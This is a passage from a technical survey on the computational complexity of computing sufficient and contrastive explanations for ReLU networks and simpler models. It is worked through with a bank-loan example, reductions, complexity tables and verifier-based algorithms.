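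### Four explanation problems

Barceló and colleagues classified the computational complexity of four problems for ReLU networks whose input features are all 0 or 1. The table applies each problem to the approved applicant (1, 1, 1, 1). A completion of a partly specified input is any way of filling in its missing features.

| Problem | Example with the bank's network | Answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
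| Check a sufficient reason | Do x₁ and x₂ together guarantee approval? | Yes | coNP-complete |
| Find a contrastive explanation with at most k features | Can changing a single feature reverse the decision? | No | NP-complete |
| Find a sufficient reason with at most k features | Does any single feature guarantee approval? | No | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Of the 8 applicants with x₁ = 1, how many does the bank approve? | 5 | #P-complete |

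All four hardness proofs rely on the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula on inputs of zeros and ones without being much larger than the formula. The gadgets resemble those in the proof that verification is NP-hard, but "and" is now ReLU(a₁ + … + aₘ − (m − 1)). Its output is exactly 0 or 1, so it can feed another gadget.

Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is in coNP, because one completion with a different class disproves it. To prove that the problem is also coNP-hard, Barceló and colleagues reduce from the problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. They build a network that computes the formula and run it on the all-zeros input. If the output is 0, the formula is false under that assignment, so the answer is "no". Otherwise, the formula is always true exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason for the network's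 decision on that input.

**Finding a short contrastive explanation** is in NP because an input that changes at most k features and receives a different class is a short proof that one exists. The hardness proof uses vertex cover, which asks whether one can choose at most k nodes of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen end. The network has one feature per node and computes a formula with one clause, (xᵤ or xᵥ), for each edge {u, v}, with all the clauses joined by "and". If the graph has any edges, the all-zeros input makes the formula false, and changing a set of features from 0 to 1 makes it true exactly when the corresponding nodes cover every edge. So such a graph has a vertex cover with at most k nodes if and only if the all-zeros input has a contrastive explanation with at most k features.

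When its features are all 0 or 1, the loan network is itself an example. It approves an applicant exactly when

(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)

is true, which corresponds to a graph with edges {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. For the refused applicant (0, 0, 0, 0), the smallest contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and these are also the smallest vertex covers.

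In these networks, some contrastive explanation always exists, because choosing every node covers every edge. Checking a given set takes only one run of the network. The problem is hard only because of the limit k on the set's size. For any classifier, a "no" answer means the decision is robust to changes in up to k features.

**Finding a short sufficient reason.** The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess a set of at most k features and ask an oracle whether it is sufficient. The hardness proof starts from shortest implicant core, which Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Its input is a formula made of terms joined by "or", where each term is an "and" of variables or their negations. An implicant is a partial assignment that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. The question is whether the formula has an implicant that sets at most k variables, all taken from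 the last term (the core) and set to the values that term requires.

An implicant is almost the same thing as a sufficient reason, but a sufficient reason explains a decision about a complete input, and the core may leave some variables unset. Consider the formula

c or (a and b)

with core (a and b) and k = 1. Neither a nor b guarantees that the formula is true, so the correct answer is "no". If we set all three variables to 1 and look for a sufficient reason with one feature, however, we find {c} and wrongly answer "yes". Setting c to 0 would avoid this here, but some formulas cause trouble with either value.

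Barceló and colleagues instead make k + 1 copies of every variable outside the core, write one copy of the formula for each, and join the copies with "and". The example becomes

(c₁ or (a and b)) and (c₂ or (a and b))

Now c₁ = 1 is no longer enough, because the formula is false when c₂ and a are 0. In general, a set of k features must miss all the copied variables in at least one of the k + 1 formulas. If the set is sufficient, its core variables alone must make that formula true, so they form an implicant of the original. Conversely, any implicant from the core makes every copy true. (The formula that Barceló and colleagues use to illustrate the need for copying fails to do so, because x₁ and x₃ from its core already form an implicant of the required size. The proof is unaffected.)

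Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extend the result to real-valued features in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They modify the network so that any input containing a value other than 0 or 1 receives the same class as the input being explained. Only inputs of zeros and ones can then show that a set of features is not a sufficient reason, so the original proof still works. To show that the problem remains in Σ₂ᵖ, they let the oracle guess which units are active, as Sälzer and Lange did for verification.

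If x₁ = 1 and the other three features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the bank approves with probability 5/8. Computing such probabilities exactly is #P-complete. This is because a network can compute any Boolean formula, and counting a formula's satisfying assignments is the standard #P-complete problem. Estimating the count to within a given percentage of its true value is also hard, because the estimate would show whether the formula has any satisfying assignments.

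Estimating the proportion to within a fixed number of percentage points is much easier. About 18,500 random completions are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But a sample of this size cannot reliably distinguish a set of features that guarantees the class from one that fails once in a billion completions.

### Why "why?" is harder than "why not?"

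The minimal explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind, so it may seem odd that short ones are easier to find for one kind than for the other. The reason is the form of the two questions:

- Why not? There is a set C of at most k features, and there is an input that differs from v only in C, such that the input receives a different class.
- Why? There is a set S of at most k features such that every input that agrees with v on S receives the same class.

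The two choices in "why not?" can be made together. The refused applicant (0, 1, 0, 1) differs from (1, 1, 1, 1) in features 1 and 3, which proves that {1, 3} is a contrastive explanation. For "why?", no single applicant can prove that {1, 2} is sufficient, because the claim covers every value of x₃ and x₄. If every short sufficient reason had a short proof, Σ₂ᵖ would equal NP. Searching for a backdoor trigger that works on every input has the same form as "why?", a choice followed by a check of every case.

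The hitting-set theorem does not remove the difference because it relates the complete collections of sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. If {3, 4} is a sufficient reason, we know only that every contrastive explanation contains feature 3 or feature 4. A smallest sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the bank with ten pairs of features has 1,024 minimal contrastive explanations. If we have only some of them, the size of their smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of a sufficient reason, but the set itself may not be sufficient.

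"Why not" questions are not always easier. Geibinger and colleagues proved that their "why this and not that?" problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for propositional logic. An answer must guarantee the outcome in both cases, so the problem again requires a universal check.

### How many verifier calls an explanation takes

A program that can call a complete verifier needs only one call per feature to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a two-class network. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, removing each one if the remaining features are still sufficient without it.

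For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the steps are as follows:

1. Without feature 1, the set {2, 3, 4} is still sufficient, so feature 1 goes.
2. Without feature 2, the set {3, 4} is still sufficient, so feature 2 goes.
3. Without feature 3, only {4} would remain, which is not sufficient, so feature 3 stays.
4. Without feature 4, only {3} would remain, which is not sufficient, so feature 4 stays.

The result is {3, 4}. Trying the features in the opposite order gives {1, 2}. The program never has to reconsider a feature it has kept, because removing other features cannot make that one unnecessary.

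The same method works for contrastive explanations, after one extra call to check that the set of all features is contrastive. The program then tries holding each feature at its original value and checks whether changes to the others can still reverse the decision.

A smallest contrastive explanation can take far fewer calls if the verifier accepts a limit on the number of changed features. For features between 0 and 1, one can express the limit with a variable dᵢ for each feature, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

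−dᵢ ≤ xᵢ − vᵢ ≤ dᵢ and d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ k

Feature i can change only if dᵢ is 1, and at most k of these variables can be 1. The program uses binary search to find the smallest k with a "yes". If the verifier accepts only a range for each feature, the program may have to check sets of features one at a time. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples.

| Explanation | Calls for n features and two classes | Calls for 784 pixels |
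|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | n | 784 |
| Subset-minimal contrastive explanation | n + 1 | 785 |
| Smallest contrastive explanation, with a limit on changes | About log₂ n | 10 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | No polynomial number is known to be enough | No useful general bound |

At one minute per call, 784 calls would take about 13 hours, but the number of calls alone doesn't determine the running time because some calls are harder than others. The early checks for a sufficient reason let only a few features vary, whereas each step of the binary search has to cover every set of up to k features.

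There is strong evidence that finding a smallest sufficient reason takes more than a polynomial number of verifier calls in the worst case. If a program could always find one in polynomial time, counting each verifier call as a single step, it could also solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ with polynomially many calls. Swapping its "yes" and "no" answers would solve the complements of those problems too, so Σ₂ᵖ would equal the class of those complements.

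This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes that starts with NP and Σ₂ᵖ and adds one more alternation of "there is" and "for every" at each level. All higher levels would equal Σ₂ᵖ, which few complexity theorists expect. An optimiser that finds smallest hitting sets would not help the program, because polynomially many NP queries can also find them. Like NP-hardness, this concerns only the worst case.

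### Approximately smallest explanations

A subset-minimal explanation can be much larger than necessary. For example, suppose a network approves an applicant if x₁ = 1 or if all the other n − 1 features are 1. For an applicant whose features are all 1, {1} is a sufficient reason. But a program that removes feature 1 first must then keep all the others.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that even very loosely approximating the smallest sufficient reason is hard. They considered three definitions of a sufficient reason, which differ in what happens to the features outside the set. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* explains that a c-approximation algorithm for a minimisation problem always returns a solution at most c times as large as the smallest one. In the table, ε can be any positive constant.

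| Values of the other features | Finding a smallest sufficient reason | Approximation that is still hard |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed alternative (a baseline) | NP-complete | Within a factor of n^(1−ε): NP-hard |
| Every value in the domain | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Within a factor of n^(1/2−ε): Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Random values, with the class kept with high probability | NP^PP-hard | Within a factor of n^(1−ε): NP-hard |

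NP^PP contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial time with an oracle for comparing probabilities with a threshold.

In the baseline version, checking a set is easy. If the baseline is an all-black image, for example, one can black out every pixel outside the set and run the network once. Finding a smallest set is still NP-complete because there are so many sets to choose from. The definition used in the rest of this section considers every value the other inputs can take, so it adds the difficulty of verification to that of the search.

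Bassan, Huang and Katz use a single baseline to prove that no bounded approximation is possible for smallest contrastive explanations unless P = NP. Their proof builds a network that computes a given formula, with all ones as the input and all zeros as the baseline. If the all-ones assignment satisfies the formula, the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, a set of features is contrastive exactly when changing them to 0 gives a satisfying assignment. In that case, a contrastive explanation exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable. An approximation algorithm may return an explanation far larger than the smallest one, but it must return one whenever one exists, so it would solve the satisfiability problem.

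They make the same claim for sufficient reasons, but here it is too strong. The set of all n features is always sufficient, and it is at most n times as large as the smallest sufficient reason. The only exception is when the empty set is sufficient, which can be checked by running the network once.

Their construction does prove that finding even a subset-minimal sufficient reason is hard with a baseline. The network computes "the formula is true or every variable is 1", again for a formula that is false when every variable is 1. Keeping a set of features at 1 and changing the rest to 0 preserves the class only if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula or the set contains every feature. A subset-minimal sufficient reason therefore leaves out at least one feature exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

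A small change to this network also gives the n^(1−ε) bound. Suppose the formula has 10 variables, and we add 990 features that the network uses only to check whether every feature is 1. If the formula is satisfiable, some sufficient reason has at most 9 features. Otherwise, the only sufficient reason has all 1,000. An algorithm that always found a sufficient reason within a factor of 100 of the smallest size could therefore tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Adding more features brings the gap as close to a factor of n as we like, while the network's size remains polynomial in the size of the formula.

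Removing features one at a time fails here because adding a feature to a sufficient reason can make it insufficient. The same thing happens with probabilities. In an example from Bassan, Huang and Katz, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the input is (0, 1). With both features random, the class stays the same with probability 3/4. Fixing only x₁ at 0 lowers this to 1/2, and fixing only x₂ at 1 raises it to 1. If the required probability is 0.7, the empty set is sufficient but {1} is not. A program that tries to remove feature 2 first will keep it, then remove feature 1 and end with {2}, although it could now remove feature 2 as well. They also show that this problem does not arise for explanations of a network's average behaviour over a dataset.

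Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that these results do not limit how well a heuristic performs on ordinary networks. They train networks to output a proposed sufficient reason along with each class. The training rewards small sets that preserve the class when the other features change, but it does not guarantee that they always will. A verifier can check a proposed set without searching through the alternatives, which reduces the problem from Σ₂ᵖ to coNP. If the check succeeds, it proves that the set is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest.

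### Shallow and deep networks

Finding a short contrastive explanation is NP-hard even for networks with a few layers, so NP-completeness does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore measured how the difficulty depends on k, the number of features that may change. If the features are binary and k is fixed, an algorithm can try every allowed change. For 784 features and k = 2, this takes 307,721 runs of the network, including one on the original input. However, the exponent in the running time grows with k, and the question is whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

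They answer it using a series of classes called W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which are defined by circuits of majority gates. Each gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The basic problem is to decide whether setting exactly k inputs to 1 can make the circuit output 1. Higher classes allow more large gates along a path through the circuit.

Majority circuits and ReLU networks can simulate each other with little change in depth. For example, if s of a majority gate's five inputs are 1, its output equals ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(s − 3), which is 1 when s is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Barceló and colleagues used such translations to prove that, for every t ≥ 1, finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features in a network with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and is in W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The result covers networks whose weights and biases have few digits relative to the number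 of units.

For t = 1, this puts the problem for 6-layer networks in W(Maj)[10]. For t = 11, the problem for 36-layer networks is W(Maj)[11]-hard. If each class in the series is strictly larger than the one before, the problem is harder for 36 layers than for 6. The bounds are too far apart to compare 6 layers with 12. Froese and colleagues later proved finer lower bounds for verification, which rise with every hidden layer.

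### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

People often say that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they rarely define "interpretable". Barceló and colleagues propose comparing types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. One type is "more c-interpretable" than another for a given question if answering it is in some complexity class for the first type and is hard for a strictly larger class for the second.

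Under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, decision trees are more interpretable than ReLU networks by this measure for all four problems, and linear models are more interpretable than ReLU networks for all except counting. Later work has studied the same questions for other models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate contributions from the features, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers models that combine several simpler ones.

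Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the question. Linear models rank above decision trees for finding short sufficient reasons, but below them for counting completions. They also say that their analysis covers only the worst case and only explanations of individual decisions, and that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement. They present their results as a comparison between a formal measure and common opinion, not as a definitive account of interpretability. Agreement with common opinion gives the measure some support, but it does not show that people understand the higher-ranked models better.

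The measure also applies to types of model, not to individual ones. Deciding whether a short sufficient reason exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the loan network's type, yet anyone can list all of that network's explanations by hand. The problem is easier for linear models, but a person could hardly read the weights of one with a million features, and a smallest sufficient reason for one of its decisions might contain half a million features.

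Another difficulty is that complexity depends on the size of the model, and different types of model may need very different sizes to make the same decisions. The bank with ten pairs of binary features approves anyone with two 1s in the same pair. A ReLU network needs only ten hidden units to do this. A decision tree needs at least 1,024 leaves that refuse the loan, because 1,024 possible applicants have exactly one 0 in each pair, and no two of them can end at the same leaf. With 300 pairs, the network needs 300 hidden units and the tree at least 2³⁰⁰ leaves, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the tree is of no practical use.

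## Cases in which explaining is easier

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network is hard because there are exponentially many sets of features to search, and checking even one of them is a verification problem. A simpler model can remove one or both difficulties. One can also consider only the inputs in a dataset, or accept an explanation that usually holds, although accepting such explanations makes some problems harder.

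### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues find both kinds of smallest explanation for these models by ranking the features.

Suppose a lender uses four features, each 0 or 1, and approves an applicant when

5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 4x₄ ≥ 6

The applicant (1, 1, 1, 0) has a total of 10 and gets the loan. The algorithm is as follows:

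1. Compute each feature's importance, which is how far the total falls if that feature flips. This is the weight if the feature is 1 and minus the weight if it is 0. Here the importances are 5, 3, 2 and 4.
2. Sort the features from most to least important, which gives 1, 4, 2, 3.
3. For a smallest contrastive explanation, flip features in this order until the class changes. Flipping x₁ lowers the total to 5, so {1} is enough.
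4. For a smallest sufficient reason, fix features in this order until the others can no longer change the class. With x₁ fixed, the others can lower the total to 1. With x₁ and x₄ fixed, they can lower it to 5. With x₂ fixed as well, the total cannot fall below 8, so the answer is {1, 2, 4}.

The method works because the effects of separate changes add up, so changing the k most important features lowers the total at least as much as changing any other k. A feature with negative importance already has its worst value, so it never needs to be flipped or fixed.

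The exception is counting how many completions of a partly specified input the lender approves, which is #P-complete because it includes, as a special case, counting how many selections of items fit within a weight limit. If the weights are small whole numbers, however, a program can count the completions quickly by keeping a tally of how many selections produce each total.

### Decision diagrams and trees

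A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, branches on whether its value is 0 or 1, and ends at a class. Barceló and colleagues study free diagrams, in which no path tests the same feature twice; decision trees are a special case.

To find a smallest contrastive explanation, give every node a number, starting from the ends of the paths. An end with a different class from the input's gets 0, and an end with the same class gets infinity. At any other node, one branch matches the input and the other requires a change, so the node's number is the smaller of

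- the number at the end of the matching branch, and
- 1 plus the number at the end of the other branch.

The number at the starting node is the size of a smallest contrastive explanation. Counting completions works in a similar way, from the ends upwards. Checking whether a set of fixed features is a sufficient reason is also easy, because one only has to delete the branches that contradict those features and look for a remaining path to a different class.

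Deciding whether a sufficient reason of at most a given size exists is still NP-complete, even for decision trees. Each path to a different class disagrees with the input on some set of features, and a sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every such set. These sets are easy to list, but finding the smallest selection of features that includes one from each can still be hard. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason, from which no feature can be removed, takes only one check per feature.

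Some questions about trees are harder still. *ExplAIner* (2026) introduces a logical language for explanation queries and proves that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no algorithm can answer one of these queries for decision trees with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle. A tree can also be exponentially larger than a network that makes the same decisions, as in the example of the bank with many pairs of features.

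### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its output. A ReLU network with no negative weights, such as the loan network, is always monotone. For a monotone network, checking a sufficient reason for an approval takes one run, with every feature outside the reason set to its minimum, instead of a verification query. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives algorithms that find a formal explanation for any monotone classifier in polynomial time, using only the classifier's outputs.

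Finding smallest explanations, however, is NP-complete for monotone networks whose units output only 0 or 1, as El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) proved in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*. They also claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for continuous activations such as ReLU. Their algorithm ranks features by how much the output changes when each one is changed alone, as if the network were a linear classifier.

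This claim is false, and the loan network is a counterexample. For the refused applicant (0, 0, 0, 0), raising any single feature to 1 leaves the output at 0. All four features tie, so the algorithm may take them in any order. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, it raises three features before the bank approves, although raising features 1 and 2 would have been enough. The mistake is in a lemma that assumes the relative influence of two features is the same at every input. In the loan network, x₁ has no influence when x₂ is 0, and x₃ has none when x₄ is 0.

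No other polynomial-time algorithm exists either, unless P = NP. Any graph can be turned into a network with one feature per node and one hidden unit ReLU(xᵤ + xᵥ − 1) per edge, whose output is the sum of the hidden units. The loan network is the case with edges {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If k features rise from 0 to 1, the output is the number of edges among those k nodes, which reaches k(k − 1)/2 only if every pair of them is joined. With that number as the threshold, deciding whether k changes can reverse the decision on the all-zeros input is the same as deciding whether the graph has a clique of k nodes, which is NP-complete. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for the all-ones input is hard for the same reason. Monotonicity still lowers the complexity of that problem from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, because it makes it easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient.

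El Harzli and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by making networks monotone. They trained networks on two datasets and kept them monotone by setting every negative weight to 0 after each training step. The network that predicted loan defaults was 60% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the best known model. The network that predicted the number of comments on blog posts had a typical error of 0.175, compared with 0.158. Some loss was likely because neither dataset is fully monotone. For the loan network, contrastive explanations contained 1.8 of the 28 features on average, and sufficient reasons contained 27.6. These explanations are valid but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

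Testing whether a network is monotone is coNP-complete, so training a network freely and testing it afterwards is not a practical alternative in general. Wurm proves the completeness by taking the network g that is 0 everywhere exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable, adding an input t ≥ 0, and outputting ReLU(g − t). If g is 0 everywhere, so is the output, but if g is positive somewhere, raising t from 0 lowers the output there. The new network is therefore monotone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

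### Neural additive models

A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up the networks' outputs. Each network can compute a complicated curve, but because the outputs are simply added, features can again be ranked by importance. A feature's importance is now how far its curve can fall within the allowed range.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding a smallest sufficient reason. A verifier puts upper and lower bounds on the minimum of each feature's curve and tightens them until the features can be ranked by importance. A binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features are needed, which takes about five more calls to the verifier for 30 features.

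The first stage still depends on a verifier, and verifying even a one-input network is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. But if the number of layers is fixed, a program can list all the straight pieces of each curve in polynomial time and find the curve's exact minimum. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for such a model therefore takes polynomial time.

The experiments compared this algorithm with the usual method of removing features one at a time, which guarantees only a subset-minimal result. The table gives the average number of features and the average time per explanation.

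| Dataset | Smallest sufficient reason | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm was much faster on two datasets but slower on HELOC.

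Bassan, Elboher and colleagues cite earlier work in which additive models reached competitive accuracy on tabular data. But these models cannot represent interactions between features, which matter a great deal for some tasks. For example, no additive model can reproduce the bank's decisions. The bank approves (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) but refuses (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). In each pair, every feature is 1 once and 0 once, so an additive model must give both pairs the same combined score. But two approved applicants together score at least twice the threshold, and two refused applicants score less than that. The same argument rules out linear classifiers.

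### Explaining a dataset

Restricting the question to a dataset makes some explanations easy to compute for any model. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove this within a framework that covers many explanation problems. A value function q assigns every set S of features a number between 0 and 1, and the task is to find a small S for which q(S) is at least a target δ.

For a local sufficient reason, q(S) is the probability that a random input gets the same class as the input being explained, given that the two agree on S. For a global sufficient reason, q(S) is the average of this probability over all inputs. One can compute the global value from a dataset by grouping the records that agree on S. If a fraction p of a group is approved, two random draws from the group have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². The global value is the average of this probability over the groups, weighted by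 group size.

Suppose the dataset consists of the 16 applicants whose features are all 0 or 1, of whom the bank approves 7.

| Features in S | Number of groups | q(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.508 |
| {1} | 2 | 0.578 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 0.656 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 0.719 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8 | 0.813 |
| All four | 16 | 1 |

By symmetry, every single feature has the same value as {1}, {3, 4} has the same value as {1, 2}, and so on. A greedy algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose loss matters least, as long as the value stays at or above δ. With δ = 0.7, it goes as follows:

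1. Removing any feature from the full set leaves a value of 0.813, so feature 4 goes.
2. Removing feature 3 leaves 0.719, while removing 1 or 2 would leave 0.656. Feature 3 goes.
3. Removing either remaining feature would leave 0.578, which is below 0.7. The answer is {1, 2}.

(The printed pseudocode stops as soon as the worst removal fails, which here would be after the first step. The proof needs the rule used above.)

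The answer is subset-minimal because the global value is monotone, which means that adding a feature never lowers it. Suppose a new feature splits a group into two parts that contain fractions a and 1 − a of its records, and the bank approves fractions p₁ and p₀ of the two parts. The group's contribution then rises by

2a(1 − a)(p₁ − p₀)²

which is never negative. So if no single feature can go, no larger set of features can go either. The algorithm runs the network once on each record, and the rest is sorting and counting. It needs no verifier and takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time.

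There is only one subset-minimal global reason when δ = 1, but there may be many when δ is lower. With δ = 0.8, any three of the bank's four features form one, and in general the number of such reasons can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

Finding the smallest global explanation requires a further property of the value function. Adding feature 1 raises the sufficiency value by 0.070 if S is empty, by 0.141 if S is {2}, by 0.156 if S is {2, 3} and by 0.188 if S is {2, 3, 4}. A function whose gains grow as S grows is supermodular. For contrastive explanations, the value of S is the average probability that redrawing the features in S changes the class. This equals 1 minus the sufficiency value of the remaining features, so its gains shrink as S grows, which makes it submodular. By a theorem of Laurence Wolsey, a program that keeps adding the most useful feature then finds a global contrastive explanation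 that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor on the order of the logarithm of the number of records. For sufficient reasons, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much the gains vary.

These two approximation results assume that the features are independent. Without independence, a feature can be informative solely because it is correlated with another. Suppose the class is x₁, and x₂ agrees with x₁ in 70% of records. Then x₂ helps when x₁ is unknown but adds nothing once x₁ is known, so its gain shrinks, which violates supermodularity. Independence is also a very strong condition on a dataset. If 30 binary features vary independently within it, all 2³⁰ combinations must appear. The polynomial-time result for subset-minimal explanations does not need this assumption.

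Local explanations remain hard to compute even when the dataset has only one record, which then serves as the baseline in the earlier hardness proofs. Those proofs depend on the network's behaviour on up to 2ⁿ mixtures of the input and the record. The global algorithm uses only the records themselves, so part of the difference in complexity comes from which inputs are considered, not from averaging. If a local explanation had to hold without exception, but only for recorded inputs, removing features one at a time would find a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time.

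**The guarantee covers only the dataset.** Suppose the bank's records contain two approved applicants, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0), and two refused ones, (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Feature 1 perfectly separates the approved applicants from the refused ones, so {1} has a value of 1. But the bank would refuse (1, 0, 1, 0) and approve (0, 0, 1, 1). With continuous features, there is a further problem. If no two applicants have the same x₁, every group contains one record and {1} again has a value of 1, whatever the network does. For a meaningful answer, the values have to be rounded into bands first.

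For decision trees with independent features, the result extends from a dataset to the whole domain. A program can compute the global value by going through all pairs of leaves, and the greedy algorithm again takes polynomial time.

### Explanations that usually hold

Requiring the class to stay the same with, for example, 95% probability instead of certainty can make a sufficient reason much shorter. But it also removes the property that made subset-minimal reasons easy to find.

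Fixing one more feature can lower the probability, as in the earlier example with two features. This happens when the feature's value counts against the decision, as x₃ = 0 does for the approved applicant (1, 1, 0, 0). The global value does not fall when another feature is fixed, because gains for other applicants at least make up for such losses.

A program that removes features one at a time can even stop at a set much larger than necessary, because no single feature can be removed from it. Suppose a classifier reads two random digits and outputs 0 if exactly one of them is 7, and 1 otherwise. For the input (7, 7), the output is 1, and it stays 1 with probability 82% if neither digit is fixed, 10% if one is fixed, and 100% if both are. With a target of 80%, the empty set is enough, but a program that starts with both digits cannot remove either, because the probability would fall to 10%.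 To be sure that a set is subset-minimal, one may have to rule out all its smaller subsets, not just those with one feature fewer.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the version without exceptions takes polynomial time. It also shows that the problem takes polynomial time for monotone models with binary features if one can count completions efficiently. For an approved applicant, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of approval and fixing one at 0 never raises it, so the program can discard all the features fixed at 0 first, then remove those fixed at 1 one by one.

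For ReLU networks, lowering the target does not make explaining easier. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) proves that a related problem, finding sparse linear explanations, is NP^PP-hard for every fixed target strictly between 0 and 1.

Sampling helps estimate the probability for a given set of features. For linear classifiers, Barceló and colleagues note that an algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time, without randomness. Neither method removes the need to search through sets of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz also leave open how to guarantee minimality when each check has some error.

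Sampling is a poor substitute for verification when an explanation must hold without exceptions. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each verifier call in their algorithm with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the average time on the credit data from 133 seconds to 5, but a verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations as sufficient, and 25% on HELOC. The samples had missed narrow dips in the curves.

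### Exact Shapley values

The SHAP scores for a decision add up to the difference between the model's output and its expected output. If the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the features are binary and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is the fraction of all inputs that the model approves. Computing exact SHAP scores is therefore at least as hard as counting the approved inputs, which is #P-hard for ReLU networks and even for linear classifiers.

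The threshold causes the difficulty in the linear case. If the features are independent and the scores explain the total before it is compared with the threshold, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In an additive model, the score is the height of the feature's curve at that value minus the curve's average height.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for independent features, computing SHAP scores is no harder than computing a model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor, so the scores can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees. In 2025, Marzouk and colleagues extended the polynomial-time results for several simple models to features with some forms of dependence, using versions of SHAP that replace missing features without conditioning on the known ones. They also proved that computing these scores remains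 hard for many neural networks. In a second paper that year, they found that the computation becomes tractable for networks with binary weights and activations if the width is fixed, but not if only the depth is fixed.

### Comparison with verification

The last column of the table concerns the basic verification problem for each model, which is to decide whether any input receives a different class when each feature may vary within its own range. Constraints that link features can make even an easy model hard to verify. One example is deciding whether the output of the monotone network built from a graph can reach k(k − 1)/2 when the features may add up to at most k. The output is a convex function, so its maximum occurs where every feature is 0 or 1, and the problem is again to find k mutual friends.

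| Model | Explanation problem | Complexity | Is verification easy too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Smallest explanation of either kind | P | Yes |
| Linear classifier | Counting completions | #P-complete | Yes |
| Linear classifier | Exact SHAP scores for the class | #P-hard | Yes |
| Decision diagram | Smallest contrastive explanation, or counting completions | P | Yes |
| Decision tree | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | P | Yes |
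| Decision tree | Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Yes |
| Decision tree | Subset-minimal sufficient reason that usually holds | NP-hard | Yes |
| Monotone ReLU network | Subset-minimal explanation of either kind | P | Yes |
| Monotone ReLU network | Smallest explanation of either kind | NP-complete | Yes |
| Neural additive model with a fixed number of layers | Smallest sufficient reason | P | Yes |
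| Any ReLU network | Subset-minimal global explanation of a dataset | P | Only for the recorded inputs |
| Any ReLU network | Smallest sufficient reason that usually holds | NP^PP-hard | No |

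## Computing explanations with verification tools

A short program can compute an explanation by calling a verifier repeatedly. For each query, the program chooses which features may vary, the verifier checks whether the class can change, and the program uses the result to choose the next query. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, the verifier must be able to hold chosen features at their original values, must report only genuine adversarial examples, and must find one whenever one exists. The third condition fails whenever a query runs out of time, and most of the recent work on these tools deals with that failure.

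### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual method, called the deletion algorithm, tests one feature at a time. It frees the feature, queries the verifier, and fixes the feature again if the class can now change. The algorithm also works when inputs must stay within a distance ε of the original input, since each query is then a search for an adversarial example with some features held fixed.

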